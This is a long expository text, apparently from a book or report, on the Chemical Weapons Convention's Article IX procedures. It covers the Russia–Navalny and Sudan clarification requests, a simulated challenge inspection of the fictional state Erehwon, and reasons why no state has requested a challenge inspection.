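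On October 5, 2021, Britain and 44 other states asked Russia under paragraph 2 how a chemical weapon had come to be used on Russian territory and what Russia had done to investigate. Two days later, Russia used the same paragraph to send its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden, three of which had identified the poison in their laboratories. They replied, and on November 2 Russia sent the OPCW its assessment of their replies in its *Note Verbale No. 54* (2021). The following year, the European Union was still complaining that Russia had not responded to calls for a thorough investigation.

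The Soviets had done something similar in the Standing Consultative Commission, matching American complaints with their own. Paragraph 2 makes it easy to trade complaints this way, because an answer must contain enough information to resolve the doubt, but nobody has the job of judging whether it does. Each side could ask questions, receive a reply and declare it inadequate.

A better answer would also have required evidence that only Russia could supply. The laboratories had identified the poison, but they could not determine who had made it or how it had reached Navalny. Most of the evidence on those questions was in Russia, and the visit that Russia cancelled might have produced some of it.

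Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. On February 14, 2026, five governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison frogs, and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have killed him. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) added that Russia had "means, motive and opportunity". Russia dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine fell outside the convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

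Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, rebutted the legal part of this defense on March 2, when he wrote to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon. He explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that this rule applies whether the poison comes from a frog or a laboratory.

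This time the five governments went through the Council. They made a joint request under paragraph 4 on March 5, and the Council's chair forwarded it to Russia the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Germany (2026) told the Council that the poisoning showed Russia had a second undeclared chemical weapons program, in addition to novichok. The Council debated the matter and decided to "remain seized" of it, meaning to keep it on the agenda. But the session closed on March 13, two days before Russia's answer was due, so the members may have debated the matter without seeing the answer.

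### Questions that nobody hears about

Very little is publicly known about exchanges under Article IX that resolved a doubt. If a government privately explains why it bought a chemical, or corrects a faulty declaration, neither side has much reason to announce it. The cases that become public are mostly those in which the accuser wanted publicity or had given up on private talks, so they are a poor sample for judging how often paragraph 2 works.

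Private consultations under the convention may have settled as many doubts as those in the Standing Consultative Commission did. But the commission's two members could check many of each other's explanations by satellite, while few governments have a comparable way to check what is inside a chemical plant.

### Sudan: sanctions before questions

In April 2023 war broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. France 24, a French broadcaster, later reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on September 5, 2024, and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on September 13. The RSF held the refinery at the time. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch cited France 24's investigation in October 2025 when it said the army may have used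 chlorine in both places. The Sudanese government denies using chemical weapons.

Chlorine is legal to own, and cities need it to treat drinking water. A state violates the convention by putting it into a weapon, so finding a store of chlorine proves little without evidence of what the state meant to do with it.

On April 24, 2025, the United States determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024. It announced this in May, without naming the chemical or publishing its evidence, and imposed sanctions that took effect in June. Sudan "categorically" denied the charge in a statement that its UN ambassador sent to the Security Council (Mohamed (2025), in *Letter dated 24 May 2025 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*). Sudan also complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, and asked to see the evidence.

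Sudan's objection to the order of events was reasonable, although the convention did not require the United States to ask questions before imposing sanctions under its own law. Once the United States had publicly declared Sudan guilty, accepting an innocent explanation would have been embarrassing. Sudan could no longer avoid the sanctions by cooperating, though it could still hope to have them lifted.

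On May 29 General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who leads the army and the government, formed a national committee to investigate the allegations. Sudan (2025) told the Security Council that its response was prompt and in keeping with "the principle of transparency". But the foreign ministry announced at the same time that it did not believe the allegations, before the committee had investigated them.

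### Three African governments ask

Mauritania requested clarification from Sudan on June 4, 2025, and Chad and Benin did the same on June 11 and June 16. All three made their requests through the Executive Council under paragraph 4, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). Guinea-Bissau sent a letter supporting Chad and Mauritania. British officials later listed Guinea-Bissau among the states that requested clarification, but the OPCW's report does not.

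Mauritania's note asked three sets of questions:

1. Had anyone used or deployed chemical weapons in the war?
2. How would the national committee stay impartial when the foreign ministry had already rejected the allegations? What was its timetable, would it report on its progress, and would independent investigators take part?
3. Did Sudan have chemical weapons, or know of any on its territory?

The questions about the committee were the most useful because a timetable is a commitment that other governments can later compare with what happened. Sudan could answer the other two questions with a simple denial, whether or not it was guilty, because Mauritania named no date, place or munition that would have forced it to be specific.

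The Council forwarded the requests to Sudan in a document dated June 17, and passed Sudan's replies to all the parties on June 23. If the OPCW received Mauritania's request on the day it was written, the process would have taken 19 days instead of the permitted 12, because either the OPCW was slow to forward the request or Sudan answered late. Chad's request took the full 12 days and Benin's took seven. The delay did little harm here, but the 12-day limit is one of the procedure's few deadlines.

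The OPCW's report records that Sudan answered, but not what it said. Sudan seems to have promised an investigation in its answers. In *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Lillie noted the response on Britain's behalf and urged Sudan to follow through on its "stated commitment to investigate thoroughly". At its July session, the Council heard from the three governments and Sudan, noted the requests and replies, and decided to keep the matter under consideration.

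In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), Arias reported that the Secretariat had received no "sufficiently substantiated elements" about the allegations. This was partly because the three governments that had requested clarification did not have the details themselves, so they could not press Sudan on them. Mauritania relied on "reports and assessments issued by third States Parties", and mentioned the American determination in particular. The United States presumably had the intelligence but did not make a request.

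Sudan also had reason to treat at least one of the requests, Chad's, as hostile. At the Council's October session, Sudan's delegation accused the United Arab Emirates of supplying the RSF with weapons through Chad and Libya, according to the Sudan Tribune. The allegation gave Sudan an easy way to dismiss Chad's question but did not make the question improper, since a neighbor has good reason to worry about chemical weapons across its border.

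### A year on the agenda

By mid-August 2025, 60 days had passed since the last of the three requests, and any of the governments could have sought a special session of the Conference. None is publicly known to have done so. In October the Council again decided to keep the case under consideration. Sudan's delegation said that the national committee was still working, despite "difficult circumstances". In its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed separate talks between Sudan and the United States.

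Those talks had produced no public result by March 2026. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States called its demands "straightforward" and said Sudan should declare any production facilities and chemical munitions, and work with the OPCW. The first demand was for an admission, as in the 9M729 dispute. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Sudan to release the findings of its investigation "without further delay", which an innocent government could also do.

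At the same session, Arias told the Council that the Secretariat had still received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action. According to the OPCW text, the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative". The case was stuck because the Secretariat was waiting for governments to supply evidence and ask it to act, while the best evidence was probably in places only inspectors could reach.

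At that session, Arias gave an example from Syria of evidence being removed before inspectors could reach it. In August 2025, experts from the former government's chemical weapons program told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The new Syrian government was cooperating, but the area was not safe enough for a visit that year. The OPCW asked the Syrians to leave the cylinders in place, but they were gone when its team arrived on January 27, 2026. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Sudan's army had already had longer than that to move anything it might have wanted to hide.

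Sudan's national committee produced an interim report in 2026, but in July the US State Department said that the committee could not replace an OPCW investigation. Sudan's foreign ministry rejected the remark, according to a state news agency report carried by allAfrica, *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). However, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reported that by July 25 the government was saying it had never intended the committee as a substitute and was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in verifying the allegations.

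Sudan also claimed that its invitations had been ignored. Arias had not mentioned any invitation from Sudan when he described the case to the Council in March. If Sudan wanted the OPCW to clear its name, it could have used paragraph 5 to ask the Council to clarify the situation, or requested a technical assistance visit.

### Documents, witnesses and named sites

On September 5, 2026, the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents, images and messages. It described an alleged stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, shipments of chlorine originally meant for civilian use, and two sites linked to making and testing the weapons. The New York Times published its own investigation the same day. The Post got its material from Middle Eastern security officials, which is a reason for caution because Sudan accuses at least one government in the region of arming its enemy. The newspaper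 showed the material to more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts, who found it credible but said that proof would require access to sites and witnesses (allAfrica).

Four days later Euronews published a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them, questioned separately, described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili refinery in September 2024, barrel-like objects, and strange fumes. They said about 20 workers then had trouble breathing and went to the refinery's clinic. The team considered the accounts credible and consistent, but could not establish what the substance was or conclude that it was a weapon. It suggested looking for the clinic's records, which, if they survive, could show when the symptoms began and what injuries the workers had.

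Former inspectors who saw the evidence in the press also distinguished between having a weapon and using it. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that the evidence looked "on the surface like a chemical weapons programme". He pointed to gas canisters apparently adapted as munitions, and said that making them would breach the convention even if nobody had dropped one. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, agreed that the material was consistent with such a program but found too little information to tell whether anyone had used the weapons.

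These investigations let governments ask more specific questions than Mauritania could. A question about a particular building or chlorine shipment is harder to answer with a general denial, because other governments can compare the reply with photographs and shipping records. The OPCW told The National that several countries had formally requested clarification from Sudan and that the process was continuing. It did not name the countries or say when they had asked.

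At the Council session in October, members discussed the American allegations, and a Sudanese delegation led by the deputy foreign minister repeated the country's opposition to any use of chemical weapons. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that Sudan was willing to continue cooperating with the OPCW.

### An offer of technical help

Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, addressed the Conference on November 23. She said that the reports about Sudan concerned her, that the Council was examining the situation, and that some states had requested clarification under Article IX. She had met Sudan's representatives and offered technical help with their national investigation. She also called on governments with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

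Technical help has produced firm results elsewhere. After an incident at a Ukrainian border guard post on February 28, 2025, Ukraine invited an OPCW team, which collected witness statements and received samples from Ukrainian investigators. Two laboratories separately found CS, a tear gas the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in grenades from the site. Ukraine had the team's report by June 20 and asked the OPCW to circulate it to all the parties. The report did not identify who had used the gas.

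Ukraine wanted the findings known because its own forces had been the target. Sudan's government, whose own army is under suspicion, would decide whether to accept help and would keep control of the investigation. Still, OPCW experts could examine the refinery clinic's records or test munition fragments in independent laboratories, and other governments would learn something from whether Sudan allowed it.

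*Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (allAfrica, 2026), the state news agency's account of Sudan's statement to the Conference, gives no sign that Sudan had accepted. The delegation said that the national committee had "initiated the necessary measures" to verify the allegations. The statement came almost 18 months after General Burhan formed the committee and nearly as long after Mauritania asked for its timetable.

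The next day the Conference approved the African members of the Executive Council for the term beginning in May 2027. Sudan and Rwanda both lost their seats. allAfrica presented Sudan's loss as a diplomatic setback, but the seats change hands regularly. Until May, Sudan remains on the Council, which is considering the allegations against it. As of December 5, 2026, no government was publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in Sudan.

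## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection would run

No challenge inspection is known to have taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the only guides to how one would run are the treaty text and governments' practice inspections. Under the rules, a state can have about five days between learning which site is under suspicion and having to let inspectors in. The first American proposal was much stricter.

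### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

The British paper *Verification and Compliance* (February 1984), written for the negotiators in Geneva, called challenge inspections an essential addition to routine ones. That April, US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere on short notice. Walker (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the idea survived because negotiators could not, for practical and political reasons, put every site that might help a secret weapons program under routine inspection.

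After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, American officials had to think harder about what foreigners might see at secret American sites. On July 15, 1991, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed giving the host country more time and more control over access. Hansard (1991) records a parliamentary question about inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, did not repeat that phrase in his answer, but said that "intrusive" challenge inspections were still essential.

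Britain had meanwhile tested whether a host could admit inspectors without giving away its secrets. The defence ministry carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). Britain gave the other negotiators a 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), and a paper on similar trials at civil chemical plants followed in June 1991, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. Walker later described the lessons to a workshop in Washington, whose proceedings Tucker (2002) edited as *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The main lesson was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully.

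This made it easier to drop the right of refusal without asking governments to open everything. But the British trials took place at sites whose owners had no chemical weapons to hide, so they could show that an honest host can protect its secrets, but were much weaker evidence about whether a dishonest host could use the same protections to hide a violation.

Britain also tried to make inspections less accusatory. In 1989 it proposed an "ad hoc inspection", which a state could request without alleging a violation, to check whether a site contained anything forbidden or anything the host should have declared. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, describes this in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Developing countries opposed the proposal because they thought it too much like a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors in their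 factories. The convention therefore has no inspection between a routine visit and one that implies suspicion.

Negotiators agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and states began signing it the following January (Walker, 2022, *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*). Under Article IX, any party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under that party's control, subject to managed access.

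### A request about Erehwon

Tucker's workshop brought together 28 experts from eight countries in May 2002 to work through an imaginary inspection. In the scenario, the suspected state, Erehwon, has declared no chemical weapons. The suspected site is the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex with about 50 structures on some 700 acres. An American pediatrician has met a worker who said a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". The United States has also intercepted a telephone call about missing ingredients for a defense ministry order, and its infrared pictures show unusual activity at night.

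Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what a request must contain:

- the state to be inspected;
- the point of entry, in this case Erehwon's international airport;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected violation, the treaty provisions it would break, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion;
- the name of the requesting state's observer.

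There is no set standard of proof. In the scenario, the Director-General draws up the inspection mandate from the American request, and the mandate mentions the doctor's report and some photographs but not the telephone call. The accuser can also leave the exact location out of the request until shortly before the Director-General has to tell the host, which must happen at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land.

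The American delegation delivers its request to the Director-General at 7:45 a.m. on Monday, July 1, and faxes it to the members of the Executive Council. The OPCW starts preparing at once. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

The Council can stop the inspection only with 31 votes, three quarters of its full membership of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, but the number of votes needed stays the same. In the scenario, the United States has a seat on the Council and Erehwon does not. That leaves 40 possible voters, so the inspection goes ahead if ten of them abstain or stay away. If both states had seats, nine would be enough.

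The short deadline helps the accuser too. Tucker's workshop noted that many Council representatives were based in Brussels, not The Hague, and might not arrive or get instructions from their governments in time. They might also have to decide without knowing where the inspectors were going. The reference number on the American form naming the site suggests that the United States sent it at 3:45 a.m. on July 2, eight hours after the Council's deadline.

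From then on, most of the deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the airport.

| Step | Treaty limit | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request | Until July 1, 7:45 p.m. |
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the planned arrival | July 2, 4 a.m. |
| Inspectors arrive at the airport | As soon as possible | July 2, 5 p.m. |
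| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after arrival | By July 3, 5 a.m. |
| Host proposes a different perimeter | 24 hours after arrival | July 3, 9 a.m. |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival | July 4, 2 a.m. |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arrival | July 7, 5 a.m. |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | July 10, 5 p.m. |

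### Arguing over the boundary

The OPCW decides that it needs 30 inspectors, none of whom may be American or Erehwonian. It has no aircraft, and commercial flights are nearly full, so four inspectors land on July 2 with the American observer. The other 26 arrive the next day with six tonnes of equipment. Erehwon will not let the first four leave for the site until everyone has landed and its officials have examined the equipment. Part X allows this, since it requires only that the team reach the perimeter within 36 hours.

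The perimeter is the line around the area that the inspectors may examine. The accuser draws the first version, which must run at least ten meters outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it can propose an alternative, which must include the whole requested area and should generally stay close to the original line. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes final.

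The host still has to provide access inside the boundary the accuser drew. The 36 hours allowed for reaching the site and the 72 hours allowed for negotiating the boundary add up to the 108-hour deadline for access. The host therefore cannot use the negotiation to postpone entry indefinitely or to exclude the suspect building.

The host can benefit from making the area larger. Erehwon moves the boundary out to a highway, a railway and the far side of a river. Tucker's workshop saw two possible reasons for this. A wider boundary keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait, and it gives the host more places to put incriminating objects removed from those buildings. Inspectors who want a smaller area have to weigh its advantages against the time they would lose by holding out for it.

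Erehwon tells the team that it cannot enter the site until 108 hours after landing. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit. The US Defense Department considered the full period the host's absolute right, but other experts disagreed. A host may legitimately need several days to find out who owns an undeclared site, get a usable map and secure confidential papers.

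At a declared industrial plant, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing and planning discussion that lasts at most three hours. The longest wait therefore applies to undeclared sites, where a violator would be most likely to hide weapons.

### Watching the gates

To stop the host from emptying the site in the meantime, Part X requires a record of every vehicle that leaves. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must either start keeping this record, using traffic logs, photographs, video or chemical sensors, or let the inspectors keep it. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter.

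In the scenario, Erehwon learns the location at 4 a.m. on July 2 but does not have to record anything until 5 a.m. on July 3, so trucks can leave unrecorded for 25 hours. Erehwon then monitors its own gates for the next 21 hours. According to Tucker's workshop, the OPCW considered such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Asada agrees that it would be worthless if the host meant to conceal a violation.

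Once at the gates, inspectors can examine departing trucks, though the host may limit how much of the cargo they see. They cannot search people on foot, private cars, or anything entering the site. At one practice inspection, dozens of vehicles drove out during a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. A worker could have driven out with documents or a small flask without breaking any rule.

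The team can also work in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, taking samples of air, soil and waste water and wiping surfaces for residue. This work can start before the team has access to the site, so at Chamberlain the team has 75 hours to look for leaks before it goes inside.

### The accuser's observer

The requesting state can send an observer to follow the inspection, and it pays the observer's costs in the host country. The observer may stay in contact with the requesting government and advise the inspectors, who can ignore the advice. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

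Having its own observer present gives the accusing state a reason to believe the result, but it also makes the host worry about spying. In the fictional Erehwon, the observer's hotel room is two floors above the inspectors', and the elevator operator will not let them visit each other. In a British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something. A host that is too strict may protect its secrets but fail to convince others that the inspection was fair.

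### Eighty-four hours inside

The inspectors enter at 5 a.m. on July 7. The 84 hours run continuously, so they work in shifts. They want to interview managers, compare production records with purchases of raw materials, and examine the equipment. The next morning they discover that Erehwon has told the entire workforce to stay at home. Officials say this will give the team more freedom to move around, but it leaves only one manager to interview, and nobody can find the keys to several buildings.

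Sampling is the most direct way to detect a chemical weapon, but inspectors have little time for it. The team needs four to six hours to set up its main instrument, a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them. The OPCW estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyze between five and seven samples on site. Inspectors should take samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends to be sure of having the results before they leave.

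On July 10, the last day, the inspectors ask to sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. Erehwon refuses and offers samples of waste water from the treatment plant instead. The samples show nothing suspicious, but they are little evidence of what the drums contain. If the team had asked on the first day, it would have had time to negotiate.

Even a good sample might not reveal everything. The convention has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals that states must report and inspectors routinely check. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether listed or not, but the host may restrict the analysis to the listed chemicals and their breakdown products. In 2002 the OPCW also required software that hid part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the chemist would learn only whether a chemical from the most dangerous list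 was present, not which one, and could not tell whether the machine was working properly. A new nerve agent on none of the lists would not show up unless the team could send a sample to an outside laboratory.

### Five rooms out of fifteen

The July 9 dispute over the research laboratory shows how managed access is supposed to work. Erehwon says the building is used for confidential government work and will open only five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. The inspectors agree and find five dimly lit, empty rooms. On the way out, their leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. Erehwon refuses because it was not among the rooms drawn.

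The protections that Part X allows a host include removing sensitive papers, turning off computers, shrouding equipment and, in exceptional cases, letting only one inspector into a room. The host can also ask inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings or rooms, though the text describes these as "of their choice", which is different from selecting them at random.

Random selection works best where the rooms all have the same purpose, like a row of storage bunkers, and badly where one room is special. If weapons work is going on in one room out of 15, a random draw of five will miss it two times out of three. A government that initially saw a 50% chance of weapons work at the laboratory should lower its estimate only to 40% if inspectors find nothing in the five rooms. Some participants in Tucker's workshop suggested that the inspectors should first have walked through the building with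 every door open, and then chosen five rooms to examine closely. Erehwon could have covered its secret equipment before the walk.

Because Erehwon has limited access, it must still make "every reasonable effort" after the draw to show by other means that what it kept closed has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of the cloth from a shrouded machine. For the high-security area, it could let the inspectors look in from the doorway, or admit one of them while the others wait outside. If it offers nothing, it has not met its obligation, even if the five-room draw was fair.

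Access also depends on the host's constitution. Part X requires the greatest degree of access that constitutional rules on property and searches permit. In the United States, the government must get a separate criminal warrant for each owner of a private plant who refuses entry. A state may not use its constitution, or its right to protect national security, to conceal a violation. Asada considers it an open question how well that rule would work in practice.

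### What the Council can decide afterward

The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters. The Director-General passes it to both governments and the Council. Erehwon receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days of that same date and goes to every party to the convention. The inspectors have to assess Erehwon's cooperation in it, so they will include the closed hallway and the untested drums.

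Under Article IX, the Council then reviews the report and considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the convention, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Both governments can take part. If the Council thinks further action is necessary, it can take measures to restore compliance and make recommendations to the conference of all the parties.

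"Address" is a weak verb for a body that is supposed to settle a dispute. Asada traces it to the United States, which strongly opposed letting the Council or the conference determine whether there had been a violation. A Council with that power could also find that there had been no violation, and the United States did not want such a finding to stop it from acting on its own intelligence. The Council can still reach a conclusion, but the text does not oblige it to give a clear answer.

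In the scenario, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister argues that the request must have been frivolous and abusive because the inspectors found no credible evidence. He demands that the United States pay Erehwon's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages for the bad publicity. The treaty does not mention damages. It only requires the Council, if it finds abuse, to consider whether the accuser should bear any of the inspection's costs. A failure to find anything does not prove abuse, since the United States needed only a genuine concern and had one.

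According to Tucker's workshop, the Council would need a two-thirds majority to find abuse. That is three votes fewer than it needs to stop an inspection beforehand, and members would have weeks rather than hours to gather the votes. An accuser can therefore be fairly confident of getting its inspection, but less confident of escaping criticism if the inspectors find nothing.

### What five days can hide

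How much the delay matters depends on what the violator has to hide. Chemical weapons production is hard to clean up, and Asada cites several experts who thought that modern instruments could find traces of an agent in the vessels used to make it, even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, five days would not be enough to remove the evidence from reaction vessels that inspectors could sample. Whether inspectors reach the right vessels depends on managed access and on how precisely the accuser can tell them where to look.

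A stockpile is easier to move. Sealed shells in a warehouse may leave no residue, and at Chamberlain a convoy could remove them during the 25 hours when nobody has to record the traffic. The accuser's satellites might detect the trucks, but probably not their contents. Computer files and laboratory notebooks can be removed at any time. The rules therefore work better against factories than depots, and are of little use against a small research program that can fit into a few cars.

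Some negotiators reportedly considered about one tonne of agent to be the militarily significant amount, and the convention lets a state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as research. A challenge inspection has a reasonable chance of exposing an undeclared plant that makes agent on that scale. But Asada points out that a terrorist attack would need far less, and the ban has no minimum quantity.

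The convention's promise of inspections anywhere also has a gap. If a state keeps weapons at a base in a country outside the convention, it must take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. If the host country still refuses, the state only has to show that it took those measures.

The participants in Tucker's workshop expected a violator to keep inspectors out of a room full of chemical shells, since refusing would do it less harm than being caught. They thought an inspection could realistically find at most a "whiff of cordite", meaning a pattern of evasions and small discrepancies. Erehwon's inspectors have found several, including the absent workers, the missing keys and the hallway. An innocent but secretive government might have produced the same pattern, and a Council that wanted to avoid a confrontation could easily choose to believe that explanation.

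### What the practice inspections revealed

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. In the Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. The OPCW had few interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary, and could not add outside linguists to a team without a lengthy approval process. If inspectors relied on the host's interpreters, the host could decide what they heard.

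The hosts' behavior varied widely. Chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections. Officials at American military sites gave some of the worst during challenge inspection exercises, where they tended to tell the inspectors as little as possible. But in British trials, inspectors also became suspicious of hosts who were too helpful, because they felt they were being led. The British advised hosts to be open wherever there was no security concern, and to look up an answer instead of guessing, since a wrong answer given in good faith looks like a lie when inspectors discover it.

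Britain kept practicing after the convention took effect. In June 1999 it simulated an incoming challenge inspection, the latest in what a defence minister called a series of successful exercises (Hansard, 1999). But governments mostly learned how to receive inspectors. The trials the workshop reviewed had used teams of about ten people, a third of the number the OPCW would need at Chamberlain. Nobody had yet tried to move 30 inspectors and six tonnes of equipment to an unfamiliar country at a few hours' notice and then guard every gate of a large chemical complex day and night.

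## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW's staff told the Executive Council on July 7, 2025, that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. No later request is publicly known, and one would be hard to keep secret because it must go to both the Council and the Director-General.

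According to the same update, no state has requested an investigation of alleged use either. In this procedure, a state that says it has suffered a chemical attack asks inspectors to examine the affected places. That state does not have to locate a secret factory, and it runs much less political risk than a state that demands to search another country. The particular risks of challenge inspections therefore cannot be the only reason governments have avoided the convention's formal procedures.

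### Iran and Guantánamo

Governments have suspected violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, according to Tucker's workshop. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that in 2000 the United States alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and had "several thousand metric tons" of agent, some of it already in weapons. Despite these allegations, the United States did not request a challenge inspection.

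The United States did defend its right to request a challenge inspection. In January 2002 John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that challenge inspections might in some cases be "the most appropriate mechanism" for resolving doubts. He rejected the idea that requesting one was an abuse of political power. That spring the United States successfully campaigned to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. Tucker thought the organization would need some time to recover from this leadership crisis. The crisis could explain a delay in 2002, but not the absence of requests over the next two decades.

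The Cuban government accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, but did not request a challenge inspection. Article IX covers any place under a party's jurisdiction or control, so the United States could not have avoided an inspection by arguing that the base was on Cuban soil.

### What the OPCW did in Syria instead

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. President Obama had threatened military strikes, and Russia urged Syria to join in order to prevent them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed abroad, according to the OPCW (2026).

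Attacks with chlorine continued, and inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration. The OPCW and the United Nations responded by creating several investigative bodies.

| Body | Question | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Did anyone use a toxic chemical in a particular attack? | Could not say who was responsible |
| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Was Syria's declaration complete? | Depended on Syrian cooperation |
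| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017 | Who carried out the attacks? | Needed the Security Council to renew it |
| Investigation and Identification Team, after 2018 | Who carried out the attacks? | Syria refused to work with it |

The Fact-Finding Mission investigated attacks rather than suspected factories. It visited sites when it could, took samples and interviewed witnesses. Greengarden thinks the OPCW used the mission to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation of alleged use, since Syria would have been asking for an investigation of itself.

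The Declaration Assessment Team started from Syria's own list of weapons and facilities. It compared the list with documents, samples and the accounts of Syrian officials, and treated unexplained differences as issues for Syria to resolve. This worked well for showing that the list was incomplete, but the team had to question the government that had written it and could not force that government to reveal what was missing.

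The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, could name those responsible. It blamed Syria for several attacks, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted to let the organization itself identify attackers in Syria, and Russia had no veto there to block the decision. The new Investigation and Identification Team could reach conclusions without entering Syria because it could use the Fact-Finding Mission's evidence, medical records, satellite images and witnesses outside the country.

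Unlike an investigation by any of the bodies that worked on Syria, a challenge inspection would have begun at a site that another government chose, and Syria would have had little warning and no right to refuse.

The closest equivalent to a challenge inspection was a series of inspections at Barzah, a research center near Damascus. In November 2016 the Council ordered two inspections there a year, with access to every building and room. The vote was 28 to 4, with nine abstentions. The OPCW told Syria on January 19, 2017, to expect a team on January 29. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and the team did not get in until late February and did not inspect every area.

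A second inspection that November found no listed chemicals in its samples and no activity that broke the convention. Five months later the United States, Britain and France bombed the center.

### Secrets and clean results

A state requesting a challenge inspection has to give the OPCW the information behind its suspicion. Tucker suggested that the United States may not have requested an inspection of Iran because it did not want to expose its intelligence. This is plausible, since the United States had kept quiet about a Soviet missile for the same reason in 1985.

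But the accuser can decide how much to disclose. In the Erehwon scenario, the inspectors' mandate did not mention the intercepted telephone call. The United States had already published its estimate of Iran's stockpile, so it was willing to reveal its conclusion, if not how it had reached it. Naming a site would have been harder. American analysts might have estimated the size of Iran's program from its chemical purchases without knowing where the weapons were. In that case the United States could not have requested a useful inspection, even if it was willing to share its evidence.

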